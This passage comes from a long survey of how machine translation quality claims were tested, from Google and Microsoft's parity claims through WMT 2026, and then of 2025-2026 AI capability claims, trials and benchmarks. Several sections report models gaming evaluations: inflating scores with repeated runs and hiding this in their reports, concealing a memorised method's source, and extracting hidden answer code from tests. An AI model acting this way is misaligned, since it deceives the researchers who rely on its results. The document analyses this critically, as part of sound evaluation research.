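| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the old system and the human translators the new system closed. For Chinese to English, that is (4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69), or 60 percent. Google described these percentages as reductions in translation errors, but the judges had not counted errors.

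The subtitle was fair, because the gap had narrowed in all six language pairs and human translators were still ahead in each. Google's researchers also acknowledged that the sentences were fairly simple and that the judges saw each one in isolation.

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) made a stronger claim in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They paid professional translators to produce a new English version of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in a WMT news test. Bilingual crowd workers then read one sentence and one translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. Microsoft's best systems scored about the same as the professionals and better than non-professional translators.

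Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations, and their system met that definition. But the definition makes parity easier to claim with a weak test, because a small or noisy test is less likely to detect a difference. Ratings of translations are very noisy. *Hy-MT3* describes a recent experiment in which ten professional annotators rated the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. Their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points.

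The claim covered one kind of text in one direction, and Microsoft's announcement cautioned that machine translation was not a solved problem.

### Three retests

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim again within months, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and the professional human version. The judges compared either single sentences or whole news articles, and judged either adequacy (fidelity to the meaning) or fluency. Each row below rests on about 200 judgements:

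| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Even these professional judges had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they compared the meaning of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole articles. So showing one sentence at a time had helped to produce Microsoft's result. Asking only about meaning had also helped, because the judges preferred the English of the human translations even in single sentences.

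One of the articles was about a service called "WeChat Move the Car". The human translator used that name throughout, while Microsoft's system variously called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads one sentence at a time cannot notice the inconsistency.

Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations of English news stories. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep some of the structure of its source, so Microsoft's system was often turning English-like Chinese back into English. Judges ranked the human translations higher on sentences originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on sentences that came from English. Among the judges, professional translators agreed with one another more than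 non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, examined newer systems on a much larger scale. They took ten translations of each of two WMT20 test sets, English to German and Chinese to English, and had professional translators mark every error they found, up to five per segment. A major error cost 5 points and most minor errors 1 point. They also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6, both from crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals. This table shows where the human translations ranked under each method:

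| Human translation | Original WMT20 judges | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| German, P | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| English, B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

In the original WMT20 results, English translation B came last of the nine translations the judges rated, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation.

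The WMT20 judges could see the rest of the document, so lack of context cannot explain the original result. The crowd and the professionals also used the same scale from 0 to 6, so expertise was probably the main reason their ratings differed. Error marking showed that, in German, the best human translation had the equivalent of one major error in every 23 segments, while the best machine translation had one in every five.

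For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had also compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of with the Chinese original. A judge who works this way can mistake correct wording for an error because it differs from the reference, much as BLEU penalizes such differences.

### Machines ahead of people in WMT25

WMT's organisers adopted many of the critics' recommendations, and the machines still did better than before. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs, and that machine translation from English to Spanish was already close to flawless. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that the human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs.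 In the other nine, judges rated at least one machine above the human translator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14 language pairs.

The faults of the 2018 test cannot explain this result. Every source text was originally written in the source language, the judges were professionals, and they saw whole documents. The organisers had also made the test harder. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to use more complex language than reports of events. For news, speech and social media, they then used a program to estimate how hard each text was to translate, and kept the hardest.

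The change from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 measures progress only roughly, because the languages and texts differed. A poor human translation would also drop out of the top group even if the machines had not improved. But the human translators were professionals doing ordinary paid work, which is what most customers would get if they didn't use a machine.

WMT25 also showed that automatic scores can mislead. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems, though it was still the strongest entry in the category for smaller models with restricted training data. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use re-ranking, and said that the human results would replace them.

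A system that uses re-ranking produces many translations of a text and keeps the one that scores highest on an automatic metric. If the organisers then score the system with a similar metric, re-ranking raises its score whether or not it improves the translation.

Metrics have become particularly unreliable for choosing between good translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various metrics could pick the translation that human judges had rated highest out of eight WMT25 translations of each text. A random choice would be right 12.5 percent of the time. For English to Chinese, the standard metrics were right 14 to 18 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, which compared the translations in pairs, did better but was still usually wrong, picking the top-rated translation 20 to 22 percent of the time for Chinese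 and about 36 percent for Russian.

### The 2026 results

WMT (2026) announced changes to how people would judge the translations. Judges would compare several translations side by side, and people would evaluate every system, but weaker systems would receive fewer and fewer judgements as the evaluation went on. Each text also came with instructions, for example about formality or terminology, and ignoring them counted as an error.

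In the new procedure, judges mark the errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Contrastive ESA* on ten English-Japanese translations from WMT25. Judges took 53.7 seconds per segment when they saw three translations at once and 77.8 seconds when they saw one. They also agreed with one another more when they saw three at once.

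The human translation also ranked higher when judges saw three translations at once instead of one. It rose from fifth, behind four machines, to third, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb. The test had only 97 segments, so this change may be partly due to chance.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the WMT26 results for 16 language pairs from the published judgements. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first of 44 entries. Machine translations edited by people ranked eighth, behind six of the competing systems.

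It would be easy to conclude that people working alone are still the best translators, and that they do worse when they start from machine output. But human entries existed for only six of the 16 language pairs, so the averages for people and machines cover different texts. A fair comparison needs an entry that took part everywhere. Kanojia and colleagues had submitted one themselves, a collection of machine translations called PseudoRef. On identical segments:

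- Human translation from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than PseudoRef.
- Human post-editing scored 5.8 points higher.
- The six strongest systems scored between 2.7 and 9.5 points higher in five of the six language pairs that had human entries. The simple average of these five leads is 5.6 points.

By this rough measure, the best systems, human translators and post-editors were about equally good. The comparison is imprecise because judges saw relatively few German texts and the sixth language pair is missing from the average. WMT26 included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

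The ranking also depends on the averaging method. If every document counts equally, rather than every segment, post-editing rises from eighth place to second. Each spoken text in the test was a single segment, while a software document could have dozens. Counting by document therefore gives much more weight to speech, where post-editors had a large advantage over PseudoRef.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic metric gave post-edited translations the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human judgements, however, suggest that the two were about equally good. One likely explanation is that the metric gives higher scores to the wording of machine translations, much of which survives post-editing.

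### Judges who took more time

WMT's professional judges are better qualified than Microsoft's crowd workers, but they still work quickly. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, cite a median of 34 seconds per translated segment in WMT24. They recruited 13 experienced translators to examine English-Russian translations from that contest without time pressure. These experts spent a median of 6.31 minutes per segment and marked an average of 4.66 errors. WMT's judges had marked 0.65, about a seventh as many.

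The experts also used a more detailed procedure, which might have led them to mark more errors. To check this, Popov and colleagues had a third group follow WMT's procedure. Its members knew English well but were not required to have a degree in translation. They took 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors, so most of the difference came from the judges and the time they spent. The experts' marks covered 90 percent of the errors that WMT's judges had found, while WMT's judges had found only 21 percent of the errors that the experts marked.

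The experts rated accuracy and fluency separately, from 1 to 100. These are five of the eight translations they examined:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 |

Two of the seven machines kept the meaning better than the human translator, but the human wrote better Russian than any of them. In 1963, Yngve had expected the opposite. He thought programs could manage grammar and some style, but he worried about meaning.

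Most of the study's authors work at Yandex, whose system was among those tested. They recommend a new overall score that gives fluency more weight than older scores do, and Yandex came third on fluency. This deserves some suspicion, although the new score only moved Yandex from fifth place to fourth. The systems that beat the human translator on accuracy came from other companies.

Popov and colleagues' study covers one language pair and one human translation, so it cannot show that machines are more accurate than translators in general. But it suggests real progress since 2020. In Freitag and colleagues' study of that year's systems, professionals penalised the best German machine translation three times as heavily for inaccuracy as the best human one. In Popov and colleagues' study, careful experts found many more errors in the human translation as well as the machine ones, and the best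 machines stayed level with it. This suggests that the recent WMT results don't only reflect hurried judging. The systems tested were from 2024, so current ones are probably better.

This kind of judging is too expensive to do routinely. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that finds errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. Such evaluators could make detailed checks much more common, at least in languages where someone has compared them with experts.

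### Where machine translation is still weak

Speech was the hardest material in WMT25, probably because systems had to work from automatic transcripts that contained errors. It was also difficult in WMT26, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on speech and social media, which came with a video or screenshots. Human translators working from scratch scored almost the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8), though those scores cover fewer languages.

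**Unusual input and terminology.** In specialised tests at WMT25, even the best systems had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender in some languages. The difficulty with terms seems to be finding the right one. The report on the 2026 terminology contest is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026). A customer who supplies a good glossary can therefore avoid much of the problem.

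Contest texts may be cleaner than what people actually submit for translation. Tencent tested its previous translation model, Hy-MT2, on 5,000 samples of real-world text and found at least one accuracy problem in 56 percent of the translations. In 21.2 percent, the model had left something out or added something. Tencent reports that its newer model, Hy-MT3, reduced omissions and additions by 74 percent, which would bring them to about 5.5 percent, and mistranslations by 43 percent. Tencent was evaluating its own product, however, and used AI judges to score the translations. The figures also describe a relatively small model, so the largest models may do better.

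The strongest models have become much better at translating languages with less text available for training, at least according to AI judges. In Tencent's tests of translation to and from Chinese, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.07 out of 100 for 32 widely used languages and 93.92 for 64 languages with less training text. Microsoft Translator, a service many people use, scored 85.74 for the first group and 76.40 for the second.

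But AI judges are less trustworthy for such languages. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores under Tencent's two scoring methods differed by about 3 points for the widely used languages (94.08 and 91.18), but by about 20 for translation between Mandarin and a group that includes Tibetan, Uyghur and Kazakh (92.12 and 71.80). At least one of the methods must be far off, and few researchers can read these languages well enough to say which. Tencent also excluded Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami, three very small languages from WMT26, from its comparison.

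Kanojia and colleagues found a more basic failure while building PseudoRef, for which they used metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. When the target language was Kazakh, the metrics chose a text in the wrong language for 54 of 198 documents, nearly always fluent Russian. When it was Belarusian, they did so for 63 of 198, mostly choosing Ukrainian. Most of the candidates were in the right language. A developer who relied on these metrics to improve a system could make it worse without noticing.

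### What people can use it for

The best systems now translate ordinary written text in widely used languages about as well as professional translators do. For such text, this meets Bar-Hillel's definition of fully automatic high-quality translation. Experts with enough time still find several errors in a typical paragraph, whether a human or a machine translated it.

On the scale that Zouhar and colleagues give judges, a translation that scores 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, one between 65 and 80 needs light proofreading, and one between 45 and 60 needs substantial revision. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 88.6 on plain text is good enough for reading foreign news, following a discussion or writing to a colleague without an editor. Its average of 74.7 on material with video or screenshots means someone should check subtitles before publishing them.

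Average scores don't show how bad the worst passages are. When Kanojia and colleagues compared PseudoRef's translations with post-edited ones, 15 percent of PseudoRef's segments scored below 50, as did 10.8 percent of the post-edited segments. Anyone who publishes translations therefore needs to check them, whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. For rarer languages, the choice of system matters much more, and fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

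WMT26 took its texts from speech, social media, news, software, education and fact-checking, but not from medicine or law, where mistakes can do much more harm. Yngve's 1960 objection to percentages still applies, because a system can match a translator's average and still get a dose or a deadline wrong. For a prescription or a contract, someone who reads both languages should compare the translation with the original.

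## Capability claims and benchmarks in general AI, 2025 and 2026

The tests of machine translation suggest three questions to ask about any claim of what an AI system can do:

- Who chose the material? Garvin fitted his 1954 dictionary to the sentences the computer would translate, whereas Carroll drew his sentences at random from a book.
- What did the test measure? BLEU can give a mistranslation the same score as a correct translation.
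- Does the result hold in use? The Air Force's computer was fast, but its readers usually waited months for the finished translation.

These questions work equally well for the general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026, and the answers sometimes support the company making the claim.

### Two claims in mathematics

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with any published solutions. It had 1,103 problems in October 2025, according to Sherwood News. That month the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open" and made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the news but called the ten problems "previously unsolved" in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

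Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and most of the posts were soon gone, according to The Decoder.

The choice of material was reasonable, since Bloom had not compiled his list with GPT-5 in mind. Finding obscure papers that settle problems is useful to mathematicians, and GPT-5 did this for ten problems where Bloom had not. But Weil wrongly presented this literature search as solving the problems. He had changed only a few of Sellke's words, and readers who did not know what Bloom meant by "open" could not have noticed the error.

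OpenAI was more careful in its own collection of scientific results from GPT-5, calling the cases "curated illustrations" and saying they were not a systematic sample. Like the 1954 translations, the cases show that something can be done at least once.

One correct proof is enough to settle a famous theorem, whereas a translation program also has to work on the next article. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture can be illustrated with two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables both have an enormous number of terms. Mathematicians know shortcuts for computing the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, so that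 the number of additions and multiplications it needs eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's size.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the two proofs, nobody could prove for more than forty years that the permanent of a table with *m* rows needs more than about *m*² log *m* operations. The report says the AI models have now proved Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

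Anthropic's model Claude found its proof and wrote it up in a 70-page paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Claude also wrote a version of roughly 73,000 lines for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, so a mistaken argument fails regardless of how fluent it is or who wrote it.

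Lean cannot check whether the theorem it has verified is the one mathematicians had in mind. If someone defined the permanent wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. People have to check this themselves, as 新智元 points out. They can skip most of the 73,000 lines and read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs in the release had formal versions. Such mistakes show why formal proof is worth the trouble, since Lean catches a sign error when a later step no longer follows.

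But Lean would not have prevented the mistake about the Erdős problems. It would have accepted the published solutions if they were correct, whether or not they were new. Checking whether a result is new means checking the literature. This was easy for VP ≠ VNP, because specialists had worked on the problem for 47 years and would have known about an earlier proof. They had also chosen the problem long before either company existed, so nobody could have picked it to suit a model.

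The proofs don't show how often the models succeed on other problems. They also don't resolve P versus NP, the more famous question that inspired Valiant's. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that solving P versus NP would take new mathematical methods, according to the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

### Trials of people using AI

Whether AI saves people time at work is harder to establish than a theorem. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

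METR (2026) reports that developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, according to Dubach (2026). They were experts doing real work in projects they knew well, so inexperience with the code does not explain the error. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence that a tool saves time. ALPAC would have had the same problem if it had asked post-editors how fast they worked instead of timing them.

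METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that might take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but could not say by how much.

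METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked them to estimate separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard they would not otherwise have built.

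Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

In its latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR compared two Anthropic models, which avoided the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of the models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

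The experiment is much stronger evidence than the survey for the claim that newer models help more. But METR used a single task with a clear numerical goal, and developers rarely get tasks this well defined. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of experience. They studied 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. The main result was that 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group (about five people).

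The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better in four of five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. When the tasks were pooled, the AI group's success rate on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit.

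### Finishing research tasks and making discoveries

AI companies also use their models to do AI research. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, on how its researchers work with agents, models that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed without human intervention 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

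These were real tasks, which makes the figures more relevant than most benchmark scores. But OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over the period. Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to run models.

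Suppose for illustration that these were the only two kinds of task. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time. If three quarters of the tasks were checks on training runs, the same agents would succeed 65.5 percent of the time. The success rate will therefore rise as researchers learn what agents are good at, even without a new model. That benefits OpenAI, but it is not an improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI notes that both better delegation and better agents could explain the increase.

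*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much harder test from a month earlier. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that method, called SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time on the specialised chips that train AI.

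GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. That fell to 15 percent once Epoch allowed for the extra time the method took and excluded gains from outside the task. Even this small gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. Even if a new method makes no difference, the best of ten runs will beat a single run of the old method about ten times in eleven. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Anyone who relied on the reports would have thought the models had come much closer to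 succeeding than they did.

The standard was demanding in that Epoch chose the human method after it had worked, and many projects by good researchers produce nothing comparable. A fairer comparison with people would give several human teams the same starting point and computing time. Epoch also used only one paper, and the models might have done better or worse on a different problem.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar evidence from two case studies. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. The authors knew the questions unusually well, though they may have favoured their own approach.

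Anthropic and METR have published two other measures of AI's contribution to research. The four numbers are easy to confuse, since all of them appear in discussions of how close AI is to automating its own development:

| Figure | What it measures | Who chose the work |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (OpenAI) | Share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | OpenAI's researchers, in their daily work |
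| 15% (Owen and Bye) | Share of a human method's improvement that the best model achieved | Epoch AI |
| 26% (Anthropic) | Share of research and development work, weighted by human hours, that Claude led under supervision | Anthropic's staff, in their daily work |
| 1.9 times (METR) | Speed of improvement on well-defined tasks, relative to Anthropic's past rate | Makers of the benchmarks |

Anthropic's figure is for August 2026 and depends partly on Claude's own ratings, which raises the same concern as DeepSeek's role in judging its own translations. METR's figure comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively estimates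 that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

OpenAI's and Epoch's results are compatible, because an agent can finish nearly half of the short tasks that researchers hand over and still fail to choose a good idea, test it honestly and recognise when it has not worked. The finished tasks still save researchers time. But reading 46 percent as the share of an AI researcher's job that a machine can do would be a mistake similar to thinking, in 1954, that a system with 250 words had done a small but typical part of translation.

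### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It resembles the shared tasks in machine translation, except that developers often run it themselves. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Marie, Fujita and Rubino found the same lack of statistical testing in papers on machine translation.

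Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure broad abilities such as "reasoning", which researchers define in different ways. About 27 percent used material because it was convenient, such as questions from a mathematics contest that does not allow calculators. The writers of such a contest choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones. That choice is reasonable in a test of students' ingenuity, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the score to measure mathematical ability in general.

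Benchmarks can also become too easy. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives these approximate figures:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
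| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. According to Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Most of the uncertainty is on the high side. A later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), gives stronger evidence of progress, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

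Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. Counting them all as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes would measure something other than its ability to do the tasks.

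Models are sometimes tested on problems whose answers they learned in training. While Epoch was finishing its experiment with SDPO, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, the human method. It never mentioned SDPO when describing its work, but it had searched the code it was given for the name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory, which they noticed because they could read what the model did. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the new model was much better at inventing methods.

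Even so, Astra did not fully match the published result. This showed that the models had trouble carrying out a method they already knew, though the leak made the experiment invalid as a test of invention.

High benchmark scores may also fail to predict how well a model does ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons: benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, and many tests compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use these checks in training as well as testing, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

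To test models on something closer to real work, Epoch gave them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The tasks come from one small research organisation, which also did the grading, but they are a better guide to office work than a contest with a single correct answer to each question.

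### Limits that outlive the models they describe

In July 2026 the Chinese portal Sina ran a story headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (新浪网, 2026), which means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent". The number came from METR's first trial, which had ended more than a year earlier. METR had already said in February that developers were probably faster with the current tools.

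Other people made the opposite mistake. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented METR's second trial as proof of an 18 percent boost, without mentioning the confidence interval or METR's warning about the data. Both sides cited real figures from a careful organisation but left out the conditions attached to them.

Some limits on what AI can do last only months. In August 2026 a Chinese science site ran the headline "Anthropic fails in its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis", about one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A proof followed in November, with AI's help. In February an Epoch researcher had tried to have AI do his work, and it failed every task. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. By October the best models were scoring 65 percent on Epoch's wider set of tasks, but because the tasks differed, comparing the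 two results gives only a rough measure of progress.

Bar-Hillel made a similar mistake in 1960, when he inferred from the limits of existing programs that no program would ever do better. People who cite an old AI failure today make the same inference, usually less explicitly, when they write "AI cannot" based on one model's result.

Not every limit has disappeared, either. GPT-6 Astra was a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it too gave a misleading account of where its method came from. Finding out whether a limitation remains requires repeating the test with a current model, which can take much longer than releasing one. Hong and colleagues ran their biology trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. Their title includes "Mid-2025", and anyone citing the result should include that date.

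## How forecasts of machine translation fared, and how AI is forecast now

None of the best-known forecasts about machine translation was right about both what would happen and when:

| Forecaster | Wording | Date given | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three" years | 1957 to 1959 | Right | Far too early |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Out of reach "not only in the near future but altogether" | Never | Wrong | Right for decades |
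| Yngve, in a letter printed in 1966 | "we will some day reach the point where this will be feasible" | None | Right | Nothing to score |
| ALPAC, 1966 | "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" | None | No long-run forecast | Right about the near future |

### Scoring the old forecasts

Dostert's forecast about "important functional areas of several languages" had not come true by 1959, even on a generous reading. Georgetown's program translated only from Russian into English, and nobody used it regularly until 1963. The European Commission bought its first Systran program in 1976 and added more languages later, with people editing much of the output. The forecast was off by at least 17 years if that counts, and by more than 60 if he meant translations as good as a professional's without an editor.

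His "may well be" makes the forecast hard to call simply false, but others dropped the hedge. Hutchins quotes Kenny's report in the Christian Science Monitor that IBM and Georgetown expected "brains" to be translating all languages within a few years.

The forecasters of 1954 also misjudged which part of the job would be hard. Science News Letter predicted that machine translation would have no practical value until a device could read printed pages, and Dostert, among others, assumed that such devices would arrive very soon. They were not ready twelve years later, but this mattered less than expected. ALPAC found that typing in the Russian was a very minor part of the cost of the Air Force's post-edited translations, though it was more than half the cost of unedited output, which was cheap. IBM roughly kept to its hardware schedule, with an experimental translating machine running by 1960.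 The linguistic work, which was supposed to take equally long, was far from complete.

Even Bar-Hillel's timelines were too optimistic. In 1952 he thought a small team could write a language's rules of syntax in a form machines could use within a year or two, but in 1960 Yngve still expected this to take many more years. That year Bar-Hillel also predicted that centres combining machines and editors could open within three to five years and soon compete with human translation on cost. The Air Force had such a service by 1964, but it cost more than human translation from JPRS.

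His claim that fully automatic high-quality translation was impossible has proved wrong. The best systems now translate ordinary text in widely used languages about as well as professionals do. The leading language models also correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in his sentence about Little John's toy box. That sentence is a poor test of a current model, though, because people have discussed it in print for more than sixty years and the model may have learned the answer. The WMT25 contest provides better evidence. In nine of the fifteen language pairs, at least one system beat the human translators, which would have been unlikely if it regularly picked the wrong meaning of a word.

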